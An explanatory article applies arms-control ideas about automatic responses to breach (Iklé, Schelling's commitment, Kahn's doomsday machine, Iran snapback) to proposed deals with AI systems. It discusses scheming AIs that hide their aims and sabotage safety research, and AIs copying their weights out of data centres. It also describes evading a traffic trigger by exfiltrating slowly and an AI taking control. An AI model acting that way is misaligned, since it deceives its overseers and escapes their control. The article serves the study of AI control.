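# Automatic responses to detected breach of agreements between humans and AI

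## What is an automatic response to breach, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An automatic response to breach is a consequence that the parties to an agreement set in advance and that follows a defined event unless someone stops it. Normally, a party that learns of a breach must decide what to do, and the decision may come late or never. An automatic response removes most or all of that decision. The idea comes from diplomacy and nuclear strategy. Researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now discuss agreements with AI systems themselves, under which a system would work safely or disclose its aims in return for payment or rights. Delay is a more serious problem in these agreements, because a capable AI could break its side of the bargain and secure what it wanted before people decided how to respond.

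### "After detection—what?"

In January 1961, when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear weapons tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, "After detection—what?" Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that inspection, however good, does not deter a government that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

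Those verbs describe different ways a violator can defeat a response. A violator discourages a response by making the injured party unwilling to carry it out, circumvents it by arranging matters so that the penalty doesn't affect them, and absorbs it by taking the penalty and still coming out ahead. Fixing the response in advance works mainly against discouragement. It does much less about the other two, because making a penalty automatic doesn't ensure that it reaches the violator or that it outweighs what they gained from the breach.

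A year earlier Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, had sorted the possible consequences of a detected evasion into four kinds:

- the reaction of world opinion;
- the political reaction of the injured country;
- military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement;
- military and political measures that go beyond restoration.

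Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget violations. Restoration is also a weak deterrent. A cheat who escapes notice gains, and one caught by the inspectors is no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The remaining option was to go beyond restoration, which requires the responding country to accept what he called a "double sacrifice" of heavier defence spending and the risk of a sharper arms competition.

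Cost is one reason injured states hesitate. They may also hope to save the agreement, or some larger policy that depends on good relations with the violator. Iklé thought many governments would rather protect that policy than punish an evasion that had already succeeded. The evidence is also seldom beyond dispute. Roberts recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to persuade many of its allies, who came away doubting American evidence in general. Roberts adds that allies may express such doubts because they find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in sanctions.

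The historical record supports Iklé fairly well. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four well-documented cases of breach. When Hitler openly disavowed the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty in 1935, the Allies protested but did nothing else. The United States responded to North Korea's nuclear violations with a few sanctions and a series of concessions. The most instructive case is the large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet leaders expected the Americans to find it, but built it anyway because they assumed they could tolerate the American response.

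They were wrong about that. Washington discovered the radar in 1983 and kept insisting on its complete dismantlement until Mikhail Gorbachev gave way in September 1989. This is the only one of the four cases that ended peacefully in compliance, and it took six years of ordinary, discretionary pressure, so discretion can work, given resolve and time. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that because they chose only agreements that somebody broke, their cases cannot show how often fear of a response deterred other parties from breaching.

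### What an agreement with an AI could be

No binding treaty with an AI exists, and AI systems cannot go to court to enforce a contract with a human because they are not legal persons. There are only proposals and a few small experiments.

The most detailed proposal is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A "schemer" is an AI that hides aims its developers did not intend and behaves well for as long as misbehaviour looks unlikely to advance them. Under the deal, the developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI stops sabotaging safety research, reports security holes it knows of, or demonstrates how it is dangerous. A third party holds most of the money in escrow until people have tools good enough to judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

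Redwood Research's proposal is aimed at an "early" AI, one with no more than about a 1% chance of winning significant control of the future for itself. More capable successors, whose aims may be quite different, will soon replace it. Such an AI might accept a deal because a modest payment can look better than that gamble. An AI with a good chance of taking over would need a far larger offer, and might ignore it. The proposal treats human credibility as the main obstacle, since the AI has to believe that people will pay years later, when they no longer need its help. People have the same trouble trusting the AI's promises when they can't check them immediately.

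Other writers would give AIs rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes legal personhood for AI, with inalienable ownership of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. It argues that an AI whose existence is secure would find a violent takeover wasteful. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests only that a stable legal status may give advanced systems a reason to cooperate.

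Humans can also breach an agreement. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) says that current AI development fails to meet certain conditions for stable cooperation, including that an AI has some way to deal with humans who defect. An automatic response in the AI's favour would be a payment released from escrow without a new human decision.

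It is doubtful that current AI systems respond to offers of this kind. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money had no more effect on its behaviour than offering to take its objection directly to Fish. In a separate trial, described in Manifund's *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, incentives did not make current models any better at auditing other models for hidden aims. Both experiments tested systems with little to bargain over, so they provide little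 evidence about an AI that has real options of its own.

A more awkward problem is identifying the counterparty. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model at once, and it is unclear whether a promise made in one conversation binds the other copies. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that the only prerequisite for a deal is that AIs "act like they're able to make deals", whatever goes on inside them. That may be enough to make an agreement, but to determine breach, the parties would also have to specify beforehand whether one misbehaving copy puts the whole model in default.

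### The response gap

Redwood Research's escrow allows for slow judgement by holding the money until a later decision. Redwood expects the AI to behave in the meantime because its payment depends on humans staying in control. This reasoning is sound for a breach that leaves humans in control. But a breach that ends their control, or puts the AI beyond their reach, also leaves no one able to withhold the payment. The response to that kind of breach has to come while it can still change the outcome.

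Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes the same point about a different kind of agreement, between states about AI. He imagines the United States and China promising to declare every very large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied, this "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be, and to have a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

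The problem can be written as an inequality. Count time from the moment the breach begins. Let *d* be the time until someone detects it, *c* the further time until the injured party has chosen a response, *a* the time the response then needs to take effect, and *g* the time in which the breach secures its gain. The response comes too late when

*d* + *c* + *a* > *g*

The response gap is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. "Secures" means that the response can no longer prevent the gain or take it back. At Krasnoyarsk, *c* and *a* ran to years, but there was no gap because the Americans found the radar while it was under construction and the Soviet Union could tear it down. By contrast, a response can't take back a copy of an AI model on a computer that nobody can locate. Versailles in 1935 is the limiting case, because the Allies never chose a response and so *c* had no end.

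All the hesitations that Iklé described fall within *c*, the term that an automatic response is meant to shrink. An automatic response does not change *d*, so it can be instantaneous once triggered and still be late. A late response can be useful, though, because a violator who remains within reach may fear a heavy penalty even after securing the gain. This is why Iklé put his hopes in measures that go beyond restoration.

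### The parts of an automatic response

Suppose an AI under a deal like Redwood's also promises not to copy its weights out of the developer's data centre. An automatic response to a breach of that promise would have four parts.

The **trigger** is the observable condition that sets off the response, such as outgoing traffic above a certain volume from the servers that hold the weights. It is only a sign of a breach. A routine backup might produce the same traffic, and an AI might stay below that volume by sending the weights out slowly in small pieces. The parties also have to anticipate the breach to choose a trigger for it. Koch and colleagues advise governments to identify likely violations and responses beforehand, but they point out that when the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely because detection was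 almost certain. A list of triggers written then might well have omitted this violation, which later occurred.

The **certifier** is the person, body or machine that declares the trigger condition met. Here it could be a program that reads the traffic log or a panel of engineers. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses "verification" only for the political-level judgement of whether a party is complying, as distinct from the monitoring that supplies the facts. If the certifier is a political body, the response again depends on the deliberation that the parties meant to remove, and a violator can try to influence the certifier as it would once have tried to influence the government. The wording of the agreement matters too, because a machine can apply a formal term directly, whereas someone has to interpret a promise "not to undermine oversight". *Commitment To Cooperation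 With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of contracts between AI agents, compares forms of contract that range from formal notation to ordinary language. It treats a contract as an external record that lets an outside authority know what the agents agreed and intervene correctly.

The **remedy** is what the response does. In the example, it might suspend the AI's network access and forfeit the money in escrow. Other remedies end the agreement or shut the system down. The parties' promises to each other limit which remedies they can use. If an AI owned its computing resources inalienably, as *Against Coercion* proposes, it could hardly put them up as a deposit. Temporary suspension is easier to reconcile with rights because, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* observes, AI systems, unlike people, can go offline for a while without permanent harm.

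The **override** is a power to halt or reverse the response after the trigger. For example, two named officers acting together might be able to restore the network access. An override protects against mistakes, but it also gives the violator someone to persuade.

Real and imagined arrangements differ in how much choice they leave the parties after a breach is detected. The American reaction to Russia's breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was at the discretionary end. In 2015 the Obama administration was weighing economic and military options, and it took no public action. The parties have somewhat less choice when they have listed penalties beforehand but must still decide whether to impose them.

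The next three models are progressively more automatic. Termination on breach ends an agreement, or allows the injured party to end it, once the other side has broken it. Snapback, best known from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, restores suspended sanctions unless a vote passes to keep them suspended. The doomsday machine, a thought experiment in nuclear strategy, would answer an attack with universal destruction, and no one could override it. A program that cuts off an AI's network access, but that a human can override, falls somewhere between snapback and the doomsday machine.

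When the parties to an agreement remove deliberation after detection, they can respond faster and make a threat that the violator cannot talk them out of. They also lose the chance to ask whether the evidence is good, whether the breach was an accident, and whether the penalty would do more damage than the offence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this trade-off for commitments that AI systems make or carry out. Such commitments can support cooperation where trust is scarce, but they can also prevent "recourse in high-stakes scenarios" and make extortion and brinkmanship easier.

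Automatic responses should be compared, though, with deliberation as it happens in practice, which can also go wrong. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors from 1991 to 2003, while the Security Council argued over what to do. The United States and its partners then invaded, believing that Iraq still had large stocks of forbidden weapons. According to Koch and colleagues, they found that virtually all of the weapons were gone, most since soon after the 1991 war. Twelve years of deliberation had not corrected the belief behind the invasion. Iraq had certainly broken its duty to disclose, so a trigger set to that duty would have fired correctly, and years earlier.

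## Why would fixing the response in advance make it more believable?

Automatic responses are fast, but Cold War strategists valued them mainly because they stop the injured party from backing down, so a potential violator has to expect the penalty. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will choose, shows how this works and what drawbacks it can have.

### A threat that nobody wants to carry out

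Suppose an AI must decide whether to keep an agreement or break it, and that humans will detect any breach. If the AI breaks the agreement, humans either tolerate the breach or respond to it. These illustrative scores show what each side gains or loses:

| AI's choice | Humans' choice | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | (none needed) | 0 | 0 |
| Break it | Tolerate | −20 | +10 |
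| Break it | Respond | −30 | −50 |

Responding to a breach leaves humans worse off than tolerating it because, for example, they would have to shut down a system that many businesses depend on, and the shutdown would not undo the harm the breach caused.

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting from the last decision, which humans make after the breach. Humans lose 20 if they tolerate the breach and 30 if they respond, so they tolerate it. The AI can predict this, so it breaks the agreement and gains 10 instead of 0. A warning makes no difference, because the AI knows that responding will still be worse for humans than tolerating the breach. This is the commitment problem. Humans would do better if the AI believed their threat, but once the threat has failed they have no reason to carry it out.

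Now suppose that before the AI chooses, humans install a mechanism that responds to every breach and that they cannot stop. The AI would lose 50 by breaching and score 0 by keeping the agreement, so it keeps the agreement and the mechanism is never triggered. Humans score 0 instead of −20 because they gave up the option of not responding, which they would have used after a breach.

Humans can get the same result by keeping the option to tolerate a breach but attaching a penalty to it. With an added penalty of 15, they would lose 35 by tolerating a breach and 30 by responding, so they would respond. Any penalty above 10 would be enough.

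Fixing the response in advance makes it more believable only because humans would lose more by responding than by tolerating the breach. If they lost 10 by responding and 20 by tolerating it, they would respond anyway, and the AI would predict this. The game also leaves out reputation. People who expect to make many agreements with AIs might punish one breach at a loss to discourage the next.

### Binding oneself

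In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that in bargaining "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. The seller knows this and does not believe the buyer's refusal to go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and the buyer cannot cancel it, the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

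Schelling also pointed out that this arrangement is weak because the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. An AI could bargain with an escrow agent or a certifier in the same way. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that the seller could not afford to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagined firms that would hold such commitments and whose business would depend on never renegotiating one.

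Once a threat has failed to deter, both sides want to avoid carrying it out. Schelling therefore advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement about whether the threat applies. It should depend on visible acts rather than intentions, even if the acts are harmless in themselves. For example, a rule might punish people for carrying weapons because that is easier to establish than what they meant to do with them. A trigger based on the volume of outgoing traffic follows this advice, but it sometimes punishes innocent conduct.

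He also suggested dividing a threat into small steps, which reduces the need for automatic responses. A government that receives foreign aid may not believe a donor's threat to end all of it, because ending it would hurt both governments. A small cut for each misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that more will follow. Humans could likewise suspend an AI's network access for an hour after each minor violation. If they would rather suspend access for an hour than let the violation pass, the threat is believable without being fixed in advance. This works only for breaches that happen in small steps, and copying a model's weights to an outside computer may take a single step.

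Declaring that a response will be automatic does not make it so. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, thought that such declarations could have some effect but that the United States should not rely on them, because the Soviets would expect American leaders to reconsider at the last moment and give them another chance. To be believed, a government has to put itself in a position where it cannot help reacting, or where failing to react would do it too much harm.

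### Why a secret device cannot deter

Commitment works through the other side's expectations, so the other side has to know about it. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on this point. The Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all human life in response to a nuclear attack. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalls in an excerpt published by WTTW that the Soviet leader installed the device before revealing it. Meanwhile, a rogue American commander has sent the bomber that triggers it.

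The game gives the same result. An AI that does not know about the mechanism expects humans to tolerate a breach, so it breaks the agreement. The mechanism then fires, and humans lose 30 while the AI loses 50. Both do worse than they would with no mechanism.

Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), require a commitment to be both observable and irreversible. If humans can quietly switch off a visible mechanism, the AI will expect them to do so, and they are back in the situation they faced without it. A fake mechanism that the AI believes in would deter as well as a real one and could never go off by accident. Humans therefore have a reason to bluff, which gives the AI a reason to doubt even a real mechanism.

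### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kubrick took his device from Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at RAND, who described it in an essay on the hazards of the arms race (Kahn, 1960). Kahn supposed that a country could build a device able to destroy the earth, at a cost of perhaps $10 billion, and bury the device thousands of feet underground. A computer would connect it to thousands of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device without anyone making a decision after the attack.

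Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He thought the machine would probably beat every existing or proposed weapon system on all of these except control. An enemy could hardly destroy it in time, because the signal that triggers it travels faster than a bomb's shock wave. It was simple enough for anyone to understand and believe it would work. It also removed the people who might lose their resolve out of humanity or because the enemy had threatened them.

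He thought the machine would be less likely to go off by mistake than a dispersed force of submarines, missiles and airborne bombers, because it would have few buttons and its builders could see where trouble might arise. He still considered the chance of an accidental or unauthorised firing too high to accept.

Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it. "A failure will kill too many people, and kill them too automatically," he wrote. Giving political leaders the final decision would not make it acceptable, since no Western public would pay billions of dollars to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than build it. Almost everyone he briefed over two years rejected the machine. The exceptions were mainly scientists and engineers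 who, in his view, had focused on making deterrence effective and neglected what would happen if it failed.

A second version of the machine, which Kahn called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, is closer to an agreement with an AI. Its computer would follow world affairs and destroy the world if the Soviet Union violated a published "Soviet Criminal Code", a detailed list of forbidden acts. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, and each code would probably begin by forbidding the other side's machine. Even if the Americans published first and the Soviets gave way, nobody could write a list that covered every provocation without ambiguity, so the first disagreement over what the code meant would end the world.

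An AI's promise "not to undermine oversight" would be open to the same kind of disagreement. But the designers of an agreement with an AI can choose a far milder remedy than Kahn's, so that each disagreement does much less harm.

### What accidents do to the calculation

The game can include accidents. Let ε be the chance, in each period, that the mechanism fires when there has been no breach, and let *C* be what an accidental firing costs humans. Suppose that without the mechanism the AI would break the agreement in every period and humans would lose 20 each time. With the mechanism, the AI complies and humans lose only ε*C* on average. The mechanism is worth having when

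ε*C* < 20

If an accident causes a loss of 30, the same as an intended response, the mechanism would still be worthwhile for the humans even if it misfired in almost two periods out of three. If an accident causes a loss of 10,000, the chance of one must stay below 20/10,000, or 0.2% per period. A mechanism at that limit would have about an 18% chance of misfiring at least once in 100 periods.

This calculation overstates the mechanism's value because it assumes that the AI would break the agreement in every period without the mechanism. If the AI would break it in only one period out of ten, the mechanism saves humans an average of 2 per period, and the limit falls to 0.02%. An AI that keeps the agreement but is still penalized in two periods out of three loses an average of about 33 per period. It would lose more by breaking the agreement, but it would have good reason to refuse the agreement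 or to attack the mechanism.

People may be even more cautious than the arithmetic requires. In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's work, Wohlstetter (2010) reports that Kahn described a choice between a defence system that was invulnerable to attack but carried a 1% risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but that a clever enemy could defeat. Most people chose the second. Kahn thought that Western governments would seriously consider less effective deterrents if those would do less damage when they failed.

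### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat can deter even if it is not certain to be carried out. Let *q* be the probability that a breach brings a response. The AI expects to gain 10(1 − *q*) − 50*q* from breaking the agreement, which is negative whenever *q* is above 1/6. If a mechanism responded to one breach in five, chosen at random, the AI would expect to lose 2 by breaking the agreement, so it would comply.

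The advantage is that such a mechanism would also respond to only one false trigger in five. Where an accidental response causes a loss of 10,000, humans could tolerate false triggers in 1% of periods instead of 0.2%. Schelling derived the general rule that the probability of a response should be as low as it can be while still deterring. His reason was that the threat might fail anyway, perhaps because the threatener had misjudged the other side's values or the message had not got through.

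It is hard to know how low that is. If the AI gained 15 from a breach instead of 10, the one-in-five mechanism would leave it with an expected profit of 2, and it would break the agreement. Humans are unlikely to know an AI's values that precisely, so they would want a safety margin, but every increase in the probability of response brings back some of the risk from accidents.

The element of chance must also be outside human control. A person who says "we may respond" still controls the decision, and the AI will expect them to choose whichever option hurts them less. Schelling was interested in threats where even the threatener could not be sure what would happen, and he thought Cold War crises worked partly this way. Soviet leaders might doubt that the United States would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor aggression, yet still fear that a crisis would escalate out of control.

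To show the principle in its pure form, he imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known probability of starting a total war. The box keeps running until the Soviets meet a demand, and its owner cannot turn it off. Kahn's machine is meant to prevent an action, but this box is meant to force one, so the danger begins as soon as the owner starts it. This limits how large the threat can be. An oversized deterrent may do no harm if it works and never misfires, but if the box's daily risk is too high, war may come before the Soviets have had time to comply.

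### Do automated threats work on people?

The best direct evidence comes from survey experiments that the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz ran in the United Kingdom and describe in *Out of the Loop* (2025). They asked people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read an ambiguous warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO must not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions the decision stayed with Putin, and in others an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

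The first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about half of whom read each version of the explicit threat. The second surveyed about 1,060 people in February 2024 and dropped the sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left Putin in charge.

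| | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

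"Not significant" means that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The theory predicts that automation makes a threat more believable and that people therefore back down. Neither the second study nor the third clearly showed both effects. In the second, the public found the automated threat more believable but was not reliably less willing to defy it. In the third, the MPs were less willing to defy it but did not find it any more believable.

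Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. Because nobody can reason with a computer, MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when one was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Neither explanation requires the threat to be more credible in the usual sense.

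Stating the threat explicitly had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought nuclear use was likely after the ambiguous warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat, automated or not. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3% after the ambiguous warning to 38.5% after an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin. Automating the threat added almost nothing more.

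Explicit threats also caused a backlash among the public. Compared with the ambiguous warning, they made people see Russia as more threatening, increased support for a significant rise in defence spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automated threats did not produce a significantly larger backlash than explicit threats under Putin's control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already shifted opinion so far that it had little room to move further. They did not ask the MPs these questions because the number of survey questions was limited.

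Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". They also stress that a government would struggle to prove it had automated its weapons, because it would not want to reveal weaknesses to an enemy by sharing the source code. The experiments avoided this problem by telling respondents that the system was real. Humans would face a similar difficulty with an AI. Letting it inspect more of the mechanism would help it judge whether the threat is genuine, but would also help it work out how to defeat the mechanism.

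The experiments are an imperfect guide to agreements with AI in other ways. The country making the threat was the aggressor, whereas an automatic response to breach would protect the injured party. More importantly, humans judged the threat, and an AI might not share the caution that may have influenced the MPs.

### Will is only one of the conditions

In the original game the AI knows that humans will detect the breach, that the response will work, and that it will outweigh the gain. A real agreement can fail on any of these points. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, sets out what deterrence needs in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The "red line" in its list is the act that sets off the response, which for an automatic response is the trigger:

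1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The party making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its capability to respond is credible.
5. Its will to respond is credible.
6. The penalty outweighs what the other party could gain.
7. The other party is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

Making a response automatic mainly makes the will to respond more credible. It can also help a little with communication and capability. A machine needs a precise trigger, which is easier to communicate, and a mechanism adds to capability if it keeps working after its owners have lost control, as the Soviet Union intended its semi-automatic Perimeter system to do. But automation does not improve detection or make the penalty heavier, and it cannot deter an AI that ignores threats.

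In the game, humans' will to respond can determine whether the AI complies. Suppose that humans detect half of all breaches, that a response works 60% of the time, and that an AI which escapes detection or punishment keeps its gain of 10. If humans find the will to respond only half the time, the probability that a breach brings effective punishment is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. That is just below the one-in-six threshold, so the AI breaks the agreement. An automatic response raises the probability to 30%, and the AI complies. If humans detected only a fifth of breaches, however, the probability would be just 12% even with an automatic response, and the AI would still break the agreement.

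The size of the gain matters as much. If a breach were worth 1,000 to the AI and the penalty were still 50, humans would have to punish more than 95% of breaches to deter it. An AI with a real chance of taking control might weigh its options roughly this way.

MIRI drew up its list to assess Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal under which the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any AI project of the other's that could upset the balance of power. MIRI considered the main flaw to be the lack of a clear red line that each side could monitor, since AI abilities improve gradually and are hard to predict, even for developers. It also doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because developers can go back to a saved copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11%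 of those it could have reached. MIRI also questioned whether governments would be willing to attack openly, and automation might address that, but an automatic attack would still have the other problems.

MIRI's remedy is to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which other states can observe more easily. An agreement with an AI could similarly forbid it from gaining the access it would need to copy its weights, so that humans could respond before any copy existed.

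## How have automatic consequences in international agreements worked?

Governments have written automatic or nearly automatic responses into a handful of agreements. The best documented is snapback, in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted sanctions. The other parties were China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and diplomats call the last three the E3. The snapback process finished in September 2025, and governments still disagree about whether it had any legal effect.

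### Turning the veto around

To pass, a UN Security Council resolution needs votes in favour from nine of the fifteen members and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). Russia or China could therefore have blocked new sanctions on Iran however badly Iran broke the nuclear agreement. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement in July 2015, the Council responds to a complaint by voting on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If the vote fails, the sanctions return. A permanent member that wants sanctions can bring them back by vetoing continued relief, so Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this mechanism a "reverse veto".

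Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution lay down the steps:

1. A state that participates in the agreement notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of another party's commitments.
2. If no Council member submits a draft resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
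4. If the Council does not adopt it, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The process is triggered when a letter from the complaining state arrives. That state certifies the breach itself and does not have to prove anything to a neutral body. The British representative told the Security Council in September 2025 that a notification of this kind "is all that is required to trigger this process", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

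The remedy restores the six resolutions that the Council passed between 2006 and 2010. These impose sanctions and order Iran to suspend enrichment and other sensitive work. The restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies lawfully signed with Iran while the sanctions relief was in force.

The Council can stop the automatic response by voting to keep the relief, or the state that complained can stop it by declaring the issue resolved before the 30 days are up. Britain and France have vetoes, so once they had started the process, no majority could stop it without their consent.

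### From the first excess to the return of sanctions

The United States was the first party to abandon the agreement, when President Donald Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Resolution 2231 provided no automatic response to this, because snapback could only restore sanctions on Iran. Iran's only remedy was to stop keeping its own promises, and a year later it announced that it would begin to do so.

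On 1 July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran held 205.0 kg of low-enriched uranium, against a limit of 202.8 kg. A week later the IAEA (2019) confirmed that Iran was also enriching uranium above the agreed ceiling of 3.67% (weapons need about 90%).

| Date | Event | Days since the first verified excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Iran's uranium stock exceeds the limit | 0 |
| 14 January 2020 | The E3 open the agreement's dispute procedure | 197 |
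| August 2020 | The United States invokes snapback, without success | about 415 |
| February 2021 | Iran ends IAEA monitoring under the agreement | about 600 |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites | about 2,175 |
| 28 August 2025 | The E3 invoke snapback | 2,250 |
| 19 September 2025 | The vote to continue sanctions relief fails | 2,272 |
| 27–28 September 2025 | UN sanctions return | 2,280 |

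The United States tried to restore the sanctions in 2020 and failed, although it followed the wording of the resolution. The other participants and the Council's president argued that it could not use the mechanism because it had left the agreement. The United States answered that the resolution names it as a participant and that nothing had removed it from the list. When the 30 days ended in September, it declared the sanctions restored. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he had to hold off because of the uncertainty. The Biden administration gave up the claim in February 2021.

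Resolution 2231 gave the Secretary-General no power to judge a notification, but his staff had to publish the sanctions list and support the committee that oversees it. Their refusal to act was enough to stop the American notification from taking effect. Disputing a complainant's standing can block a trigger, as it did here, even though the text seemed to leave nobody any discretion.

The E3 invoked snapback more carefully in 2025. In a letter to the UN on 8 August, they warned that they would invoke it unless Iran agreed to a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted a limited extension of the resolution (E3, 2025). Iran would have had to resume negotiations and address concerns about its nuclear activities. The E3 considered Iran's response inadequate and sent the snapback notification on 28 August.

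South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, introduced the required draft during the 30 days but delayed the vote while talks continued. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains that the agreement did not satisfy the Europeans because Iran had accepted no deadlines and nobody could verify its compliance before the 30 days ran out.

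South Korea's draft received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the agreement by six months failed by the same margin a week later. Both fell well short of the nine votes they needed, so no permanent member had to use the reverse veto. The reverse veto still mattered because it meant Russia and China had to find a majority for sanctions relief, whereas under the normal rules either could have blocked sanctions alone.

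The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 28 September, which was 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, so accounts differ on the date.

### Six years to start, thirty days to finish

The automatic procedure took only 30 of the 2,280 days, a little over 1%. Detection took almost no time, since the IAEA had instruments inside the plants and Iran announced much of what it was doing. The delay came from the decision to start the procedure, which is the term *c* in the inequality for the response gap.

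Counting from the first excess is a little unfair, because Iran was only 2.2 kg over the limit, and few governments would restore six resolutions' worth of sanctions for an excess of about 1%. But the breaches soon became serious. *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025), the notification that the E3's representatives circulated at the UN, lists them with dates. By November 2019 Iran had resumed enrichment at Fordow, where the agreement prohibited it. By May 2025 its total stock was more than 40 times the limit and included 408.6 kg enriched up to 60%, over nine times the amount from which the IAEA considers that a country might be able to make a bomb.

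The E3 say they waited because they were trying to save the agreement. They opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, extended its timetable, and took part in negotiations in 2021 and 2022 to bring both Iran and the United States back into compliance. By their account, Iran rejected two proposed settlements in 2022. Iklé had described these hesitations, and snapback did not remove them because it began only when a government chose to write a letter.

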